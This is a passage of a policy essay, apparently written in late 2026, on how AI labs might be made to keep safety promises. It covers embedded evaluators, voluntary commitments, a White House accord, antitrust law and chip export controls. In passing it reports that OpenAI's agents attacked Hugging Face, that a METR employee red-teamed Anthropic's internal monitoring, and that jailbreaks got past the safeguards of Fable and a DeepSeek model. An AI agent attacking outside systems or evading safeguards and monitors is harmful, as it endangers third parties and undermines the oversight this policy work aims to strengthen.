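In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company, check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take without anyone else's agreement.

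On the same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk of xAI also backed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang likewise thought each company should simply hold back any product it had doubts about, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

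Anthropic acted on its promise within five weeks, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun work. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can black out narrowly defined details, and METR may object in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of a risk report, needs permission to publish.

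OpenAI followed a month later with a more limited version. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as unfinished models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each assessor has a set task. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work examining how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour.

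Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics said the arrangements fell far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

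In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it breaks Altman's pledge. He later wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was giving fully employee-like access, because protecting trade secrets makes that expensive. So a rival did copy the leader quickly, but it did less than it had promised. Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months before the pledge, and OpenAI badly needed to reassure people.

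Giving outsiders access does produce information. METR reported that one of its employees spent three weeks earlier in 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In November METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That review was separate from the embedded programme and began before it. Anthropic removed much of the material from the published version, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the removed details could have shown other companies how to go faster.

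METR could report the acceleration but had no power to stop it. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). It had also paused new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better, and barred each new frontier model from helping to build its successors for 14 days, except in safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If Anthropic kept developing at twice the previous year's speed but lost six full weeks, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as in that year.

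Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases are weak evidence that Google rejected pacing, since it had presumably begun training the models before Amodei's first essay.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Nine months before that delay, Anthropic had abandoned a stronger commitment. In its 2023 policy, it promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. In the October 2024 revision, it still promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced that promise with published safety goals and regular risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

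Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. He argued that the world would be no safer if one company stopped while the others moved ahead quickly. Tech Trenches accepts this argument but is alarmed that the industry's strongest promise lasted only until it became a disadvantage. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $380 billion in the meantime, though Tech Trenches does not claim that this is why the promise ended.

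In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the revised policy is a plan rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. He also complains that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. The policy has one list of what Anthropic will do alone and another of what it thinks every company should have to do. Mowshowitz agrees with the commentator Peter Wildeford that if Anthropic does not follow the second list at least while it is ahead, its experiment in self-governance has largely failed.

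Anthropic's later conduct falls short of that standard. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build the next one, while Anthropic's own rule requires 14 days. If a company trains three frontier models a year and each wait delays the next model by its full length, a 14-day wait adds 42 days of delay a year and a 90-day wait adds 270. The true delay would be shorter, because staff and older models could keep working, but a company that accepted the longer wait alone would still fall much further behind.

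Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead that stops for six weeks gives up almost half its lead. One only a month ahead falls behind and, by Amodei's reasoning, then has less power to get others to follow. A company with so small a lead is in the position of the leader in hegemonic stability theory that has the most to lose by restraining itself. The November delay shows that such a company can still take a short pause of its own choosing. But it could hardly promise a pause of unknown length, which is the promise that would matter if its models became dangerous.

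Kaplan's argument overlooks the danger from the pausing company's own models. A pause removes that danger, which could be a large part of the total if the company has the most capable model, though its rivals' models stay as dangerous as before. How much safer the world becomes depends on how soon a less careful rival catches up.

### How well companies keep voluntary promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, on matters such as outside testing and model security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed against a detailed guide based on these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over 50 per cent. On protecting model weights, the files needed to copy a model, the average was 17 per cent,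 and 11 companies scored zero.

The scores are based on what companies had publicly disclosed. A company that guards its models well but says little about it would therefore score badly, and companies have good reason to say little about security. The low average shows that outsiders could not confirm that companies had kept their word, but it does not show that companies broke it.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set out what levels of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from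 all 12 would have scored 52 per cent. Most of the frameworks did not specify the capabilities at which the company would pause development, although this was an important part of the Seoul promise. The study graded only the documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In 2023 Anthropic said that by the time it reached its third level of safeguards, it would define the fourth, including the warning signs that a model was approaching that level. It treated Claude Opus 4 as a third-level model in May 2025 without having published those warning signs. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. A count of broken rules would not include this case, just as it would not include Canada's departure from the Kyoto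 Protocol.

Evidence from older industries covers a longer period. American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care after the gas disaster at Bhopal in 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. The programme had no serious penalties at the time, so a poor performer could join for its reputation and change little.

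### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is to have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems;
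- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of its board that oversees the rest.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and none of its four controls limits the pace of development. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead while the companies policed themselves.

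Zuckerberg, who had seen no need for a general slowdown, called the accord a significant positive step, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord won broader support than pacing because it required much less. It may also have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet. In November the company presented its assessors as part of its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that it did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. A narrow six-week review arguably satisfies the accord but plainly falls short of employee-like access.

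The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and under the accord's text, laws might later include its measures. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised outside evaluation before they signed, so their use of evaluators is weak evidence that the accord changed anything. Whether Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI use outside evaluators will be better evidence.

### Private rules with the law behind them

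Few people in this debate defend self-regulation alone. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust it as a complete solution. The more serious proposal is that private experts inspect companies, while the law requires companies to admit them and punishes those that fail. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that political institutions move far too slowly for AI, and private evaluators can revise a test much faster than Congress can amend a law. They can also pay the salaries needed to attract specialists.

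Amodei's November essay outlines a law of this kind. It would require risk assessments, embedded evaluators, the longer waiting period and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Representative Greg Casar considers the proposal too weak and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

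The American nuclear industry shows how private inspection and government authority can work together. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere would have hurt them all. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how the institute warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant for years with little result. The plant's management changed after the government's regulator ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. Amodei appeals to a similar shared interest when he asks every developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. But the electricity companies mostly had local monopolies and could share their methods freely, which AI developers cannot do.

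Companies may also promise less when the law enforces their promises. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic responded by writing a separate, weaker framework for the law, with no binding commitments on its internal use of models. If a law enforces whatever a company chooses to write, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to write less, so the law itself has to set a minimum.

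### Capture

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues from a start-up's perspective that rules only companies with large legal teams can afford to follow would let incumbents keep new competitors out. Amodei answers that the state laws he supported exempt smaller companies, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that the exemptions spare them.

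Anthropic's draft bill proposed overriding state laws, which gave critics some support for their case. In his November essay, Amodei instead wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm.

Companies can capture evaluators as well as lawmakers. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Accenture, one of its evaluators, also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and the two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

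An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the choice of auditor matters a lot. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories then polluted less. A law on frontier AI could similarly have a public body assign and pay evaluators, although few organisations can do the work, so a lottery would have few to choose from.

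### Antitrust law

Anthropic can delay its own model whenever it likes, but it is not free to arrange for its rivals to do the same. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit production, and a pact to slow AI development could look like such an agreement. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

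A good motive may not protect companies from antitrust law when they agree on common rules. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. There is also good reason to be suspicious of such agreements, because AI companies that met to agree on a safe pace could agree to put off expensive safeguards. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers over an agreement to share pollution-control technology, alleging that they had used the agreement to delay the technology.

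However, companies are free to lobby together for a law, and if Congress set the waiting period, they would not need an agreement. An American law would still not cover developers that neither work nor sell in the United States. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a 90-day wait delayed a new American model by the full 90 days, it would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and the next model would face the same wait.

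## Can the United States and its allies impose AI rules through chips and model access?

Developers beyond the reach of American law probably still need chips that the United States and its allies control. Taiwan's TSMC and the Dutch company ASML dominate two stages of production, and O'Keefe (2024) estimates in *Chips for Peace* that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 per cent of the chip supply chain's value. Together, these countries could sell chips, and access to the models trained on them, only to countries that obey a safety rule.

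### How conditional access would work

For the training-run rule, which forbids runs above a set size without an outside safety evaluation, the method would have five steps:

1. The governments that host the main suppliers agree on the rule and on a common list of chips and chipmaking tools.
2. They sell these freely to any country that puts the rule into law and lets others check that it enforces it.
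3. They refuse to sell to countries that reject the rule. The United States can also claim authority over foreign products made with American technology.
4. A country that refuses keeps the chips it already has, but these wear out or fall behind within a few years.
5. Sales resume once the country complies.

Whether a country gives in depends on what else it could buy and how far it trusts the suppliers. Suppose that American and allied chips and models are worth V to it, and that substitutes would provide a share s of that value. Obeying the rule costs c, and there is a chance r that the suppliers will cut the country off even if it obeys. Obeying is worthwhile if

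(1 − r)(1 − s)V ≥ c.

For example, let V be 20 and c be 6. If substitutes are half as good and the suppliers are completely reliable, access is worth 10 more than the substitutes, which is more than the 6 it costs to obey, so the country obeys. If there is an even chance of being cut off even if it obeys, that advantage is worth only 5, and the country refuses. It also refuses if the suppliers are reliable but add trade demands that cost it another 5, because the total cost is then 11. Using chips to win trade concessions therefore makes them less useful for enforcing safety rules.

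A country that expects to get no chips no matter what it does has an r of 1, so it gains nothing by obeying, however badly it needs the chips.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, named his plan after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology. Members would make three commitments:

- **Safety regulation.** Each member would hold frontier developers on its territory to common standards against catastrophic risks. It would find those developers by monitoring the largest cloud computing companies.
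- **Benefit-sharing.** The countries that gain most from AI would help the others, for instance with cheap access to models, reserved computing power or cash.
- **Non-proliferation.** Members would keep high-risk systems away from non-members through export controls and protection against theft.

Benefit-sharing compensates states for the burden of regulation, and non-proliferation stops outsiders from undercutting both regulation and benefit-sharing. A central organisation would publish standards, and members would write them into their own laws, as countries do with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations. The organisation's inspectors, reviewers from other members and the intelligence agencies of the strongest states would look for lapses. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software.

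O'Keefe warns that a state might collect its share of chips and models and then leave. Lending computing power from data centres in other countries would reduce this risk, because the owners could switch it off. But the recipient would also be more exposed to being cut off for reasons unrelated to safety.

He also doubts that governments would regulate their own AI projects, or their national champions, as strictly as they would regulate other developers. He expects that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the arrangement unless China were admitted.

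### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei proposed a similar coalition with a more political purpose in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves, deny them to adversaries and coordinate their safety rules. They would also defend one another against hostile uses of AI and reject AI-powered repression. Amodei argues that a country three years behind in AI would be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, so he wants democracies to hold the lead.

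The coalition would start with democracies that already agree and later admit other countries that meet its standards. Amodei wants membership to become steadily more attractive, and staying outside less so, until ideally the whole world joins.

The additional conditions make joining less attractive. An authoritarian government might accept tests of whether AI models can help with biological weapons but refuse to give up AI surveillance of its citizens, so a coalition that insisted on both would get neither. Amodei would probably accept that loss, since he considers AI-powered repression a major danger in itself. O'Keefe's plan could bring more states under a safety rule because it leaves open whether members must be democracies.

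The Decoder described Amodei's approach as Cold War logic. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects in more detail, arguing that a closed group cannot verify what happens outside it, where some of the greatest dangers may be. Ryan also argues that states will not regard rules as legitimate if they had no part in writing them. Developing countries appear in the essay only as possible recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and cyber defences. Ryan wants the United Nations to start work on verification, and wants a body with wider support than any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems.

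The objection about verification is stronger than the one about legitimacy. Members of a coalition could watch outsiders with satellites and spies, but they could not inspect their data centres. The coalition might get other countries to pass AI safety laws that they had little say in writing, as the Financial Action Task Force did with its standards, but those laws would achieve less if the governments had no interest in enforcing them.

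### What buyers have had to do so far

The United States has restricted AI technology in several ways since 2022, but it has rarely made access depend on a safety rule.

| Measure | What it covers | What a buyer or country must do | Is the condition a safety rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, from October 2022 | Advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China | Obtain a licence | No |
| Diffusion Rule, published January 2025 but never enforced | Large chip purchases by most countries, and the most powerful models' weights | Secure the data centres, report on them, or sign a deal with the United States | Only as protection against theft and diversion |
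| H200 sales to China | One advanced Nvidia chip | The United States collects a 25 per cent fee | No |
| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | Cooperation on supply chains | Share the group's security aims | No |
| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Foreign access to two models | Anthropic had to satisfy the Commerce Department | Partly, but there was no published standard |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chips abroad that Chinese companies rent, and chip exports to certain countries | Obtain a licence and prevent diversion | No |

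The first chip controls were a security measure meant to slow China down. They cut China off because it was China and because of what its armed forces might do with the chips. China could not have regained access by requiring outside evaluations, so the controls gave it no reason to require them. Four years of chip controls have therefore not tested whether China would accept a safety rule in exchange for chips.

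Chips also got past the controls. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites estimates that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips reached China through grey markets after October 2022. It adds that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

The computing power of a million downgraded Nvidia chips depends on which models they were. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, while the H20 is only about 15 per cent as fast as the H100. A million chips could therefore equal from 150,000 to a million H100s. At the speeds assumed earlier, that is enough for between one and ten simultaneous month-long training runs of 10²⁶ operations.

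Enforcement has been weak for such an ambitious policy. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, had not blacklisted a new company or organisation since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008. But the bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

The American government has also relaxed some of its restrictions for money, agreeing to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee on the exports. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The analyst Pablo Chavez, quoted by CEPA, another research institute, summarised the policy as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." When it agreed to the sales, the United States was asking its partners to coordinate their export controls.

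### The Diffusion Rule

President Biden's administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It came closer to conditional access than any other rule, but it never took effect. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that it divided countries into three groups. Close allies would have been able to buy chips almost freely, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, would have been able to buy none.

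Most countries fell in the middle group, where a company could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Each country could have up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the United States. Data centre companies could exceed the caps if they met strict security standards and reported regularly. Even then, they could not build the largest data centres in much of the world.

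This gave middle-group countries something to gain by changing their conduct. Since 50,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in two months, another 50,000 was a valuable reward. To earn it, countries had to protect chips and model weights from theft and diversion, which matters for safety because a stolen model is no longer under its developer's safeguards. But a company could meet every security standard and still train a model that nobody outside the company had evaluated. A later version could have added the training-run rule to the conditions.

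The design did not specify how a country could move from the middle group to the favoured one, a flaw that any successor would need to correct. Partners such as India and Israel complained about being left out of the favoured group. The Carnegie Endowment recommended telling countries openly that they could move up.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The Carnegie Endowment had warned that replacing it with separate deals for each country would overwhelm American officials, since a single agreement between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company, had taken months. Such deals could include safety conditions, but each government would try to negotiate weaker ones.

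### Pax Silica and the remote-access rule

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supplies for AI, from minerals to chips. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, such as ports and energy networks, according to VOA.

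Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reproduces the State Department's announcement, lists five proposed working groups. One would deal with AI security and resilience and might eventually take up model testing. The other four would cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, and safe harbours and security hubs for those supply chains. Pax Silica is the kind of coalition Amodei wants, but without his safety rules. CEPA adds that the duties of the coalition's members are vague. China's foreign ministry opposed closed groups, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain.

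On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to make it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips in other countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres anywhere to have a licence to receive advanced chips if they will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

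The rule's threshold is low enough to stop a rented frontier run. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. In a month, those chips could perform about 8 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of a 10²⁶-operation run.

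The United States also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. It may punish countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. As in Chips for Peace, a follower can therefore lose access through its own conduct, but here that conduct is helping China. Malaysia could lose chips for letting a Chinese company rent too many of them, but the rule does not require Malaysia to make anyone evaluate a dangerous model.

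### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

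Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The company replied that the method had exposed only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the concern, so it is hard for outsiders to judge who was right.

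On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

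This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. It secured compliance faster than anything else described so far, because a company with its staff and computers in the United States could hardly refuse. It also strengthened a nominally voluntary rule, an executive order from earlier in June that invites developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that route. When the department eased its restrictions on 26 June, another developer released its new models to a small group first, at the government's request.

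However, the order had serious weaknesses as a way of enforcing safety rules. Anthropic had no published standard showing what it had done wrong or how to correct it. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision. Anthropic supports the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

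The legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the order treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the bureau had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The bureau's authority to issue the November rule is similarly uncertain, since it had asked Congress for new powers over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights, so letters to single companies are the only control on models that the United States has enforced.

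Foreign customers lost access even though they had broken no rule. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, calls the power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argues that it will be hard to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models when American ones might become unavailable overnight. The June order probably raised other countries' estimate of r in the earlier condition.

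### How long the lead lasts

A leading power can use access to its models to enforce rules only while those models are clearly better than the alternatives. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, which is close to Amodei's estimate. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

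Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that America's lead over China in AI is small because of rented and smuggled chips and distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. It says the lead could grow to 12 to 24 months if the United States closed the gaps in its controls. It cites a study's forecast that America will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI companies if the controls become stricter.

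A rough calculation supports that range. Suppose that training methods become three times as efficient each year, and that each side's computing power doubles. The capability a country can reach then grows as if its compute were increasing sixfold a year. A country with one-eleventh of the compute would be behind by

ln 11 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years,

or about 16 months. The true gap could be smaller, because a country with few chips can concentrate them on one project while its rival spreads many chips across several companies and millions of customers.

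Thailand, under constant pressure, took sixteen months to get off the Financial Action Task Force's lists after being moved to a more serious one. That is not long for changing another country's laws, but if American models are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a country that refused an American safety rule could have an equally good Chinese model before negotiations finished.

Control of chips should last longer than a lead in models. A Chinese company can release an open-weight model once and let every country copy it, but it has to manufacture each chip. According to an analysis cited by Anthropic, Huawei's chips will provide only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If so, China would have few chips to spare for other countries. Countries that want large data centres therefore depend on American and allied chips far more than countries that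 only want to use a good model.

Denying American models to other countries could also make the world less safe, because users who lose access may turn to models with weaker safeguards. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model from China complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic cites this result as a reason for America to stay ahead, but it is equally a reason not to drive foreign users away from American models.

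### Does denial speed up substitutes?

CSIS argues that the controls encourage China to replace American technology, and that the Chinese government has used them to justify large investments in its own chip companies. Devices that track or restrict chips could have the same effect elsewhere. In the 1990s the American government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys it would have held, and foreign companies won customers by selling products without it. In July 2025, shortly after the United States allowed sales of the H20 to resume, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the chip. Nvidia denied that there were any.

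Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chips anyway. Anthropic points out that China launched its main chip-independence programmes years before 2022 and still cannot make the most advanced chips in large numbers. Chinese AI executives say the chip shortage is one of their main problems. Anthropic also argues that scarcity will not make Chinese developers more inventive, because finding better methods takes many experiments, which also require compute. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the production figures support it for the next year or two.

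Export controls can strengthen a country's wish to make its own chips while depriving it of the tools to do so. So far the lack of tools is easier to see, because China's chip output remains small. The stronger motivation could matter more over a decade, and nobody can observe how fast China's industry would have grown without the controls. The dispute over the H20 suggests that lifting the controls would not fully restore China's dependence on American chips, since the Chinese government was already discouraging reliance on those the country could buy.

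### Will the allies stay in?

The United States cannot cut off the supply of chips on its own. The Netherlands and Japan make essential chipmaking tools, and the Carnegie Endowment warned that such partners might refuse further restrictions, or even lift existing ones, if American policy shut them out. They have good reason to expect a say, as they had in CoCom, the Western export-control body of the Cold War. CEPA noted that Taiwan and the Netherlands were only guests in Pax Silica and that Germany was absent. None of the three signed the San Francisco Declaration.

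Three of America's nine partners faced new chip restrictions on the day they signed a promise of closer cooperation. The remote-access rule announced that day requires licences for chips going to Singapore. Holland & Knight reports that the rule also restricts sales to the United Arab Emirates, except among approved companies, and will disrupt Israeli chip designers that lack prior approval. Worries about smuggling through Singapore or the Emirates may be justified, but the restrictions gave other countries little reason to think that joining would protect them.

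China can also retaliate. It processes about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and makes 94 per cent of permanent magnets, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in response to American chip controls. It has suspended some of its other mineral controls until January 2027. A coalition that threatened to tighten chip controls unless China adopted a safety rule would have to expect similar measures, which would hurt some members more than others.

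### Would followers trust the leader?

A country that changed its laws to get American chips would want assurance that the terms would last, and the record since 2025 is discouraging. A company that began upgrading its data centres to meet the Diffusion Rule's standards would have found within four months that the standards no longer mattered. The United States also restricted and then allowed H20 sales, agreed to sell China the better H200, and cut off access to Anthropic's models before restoring it within three weeks. Each change may have been sensible, but together they show how easily one government can change the terms.

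O'Keefe anticipated this problem and suggested that countries coordinating export controls might adopt formal procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the most powerful members. For example, they could require a vote and published evidence that a member had broken the safety rule before cutting it off. This would leave the leading country less free to use chips for purposes other than enforcing the safety rule, as the United States has most often done.

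The supporters' best reply is that even an unreliable leader can reduce the danger by staying ahead. Anthropic argues that when American and Chinese developers are almost level, companies rush their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. It says a larger lead would give American companies time for safety work, and it expects talks with China to go better from a position of strength. The claim about time is plausible, since Anthropic could delay its own training in November without losing its whole lead over Chinese developers. But a lead only gives developers the time, and the United States still had no binding federal rule that would make them use it for safety.

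If Congress adopted the training-run rule, chips could help spread it. The countries most likely to accept the rule in exchange for chips are those that host or want large data centres but cannot make the chips themselves, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Few have a frontier developer of their own, but their agreement would still be useful because it would stop American companies from moving unevaluated training runs abroad. China makes some of its own chips and has no reason to expect that complying would get it more, so the same offer would do little to change its developers' behaviour.

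## Can broadly shared institutions make AI developers and states comply?

When the United States restricts chip exports, it alone decides which countries deserve to lose access. Supporters of shared institutions want that decision made by a body in which many countries have a say. Most of their designs still use trade restrictions as the penalty because an AI body, like the nuclear inspectorate, could not punish anyone itself.

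### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The organization would set minimum safety standards, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

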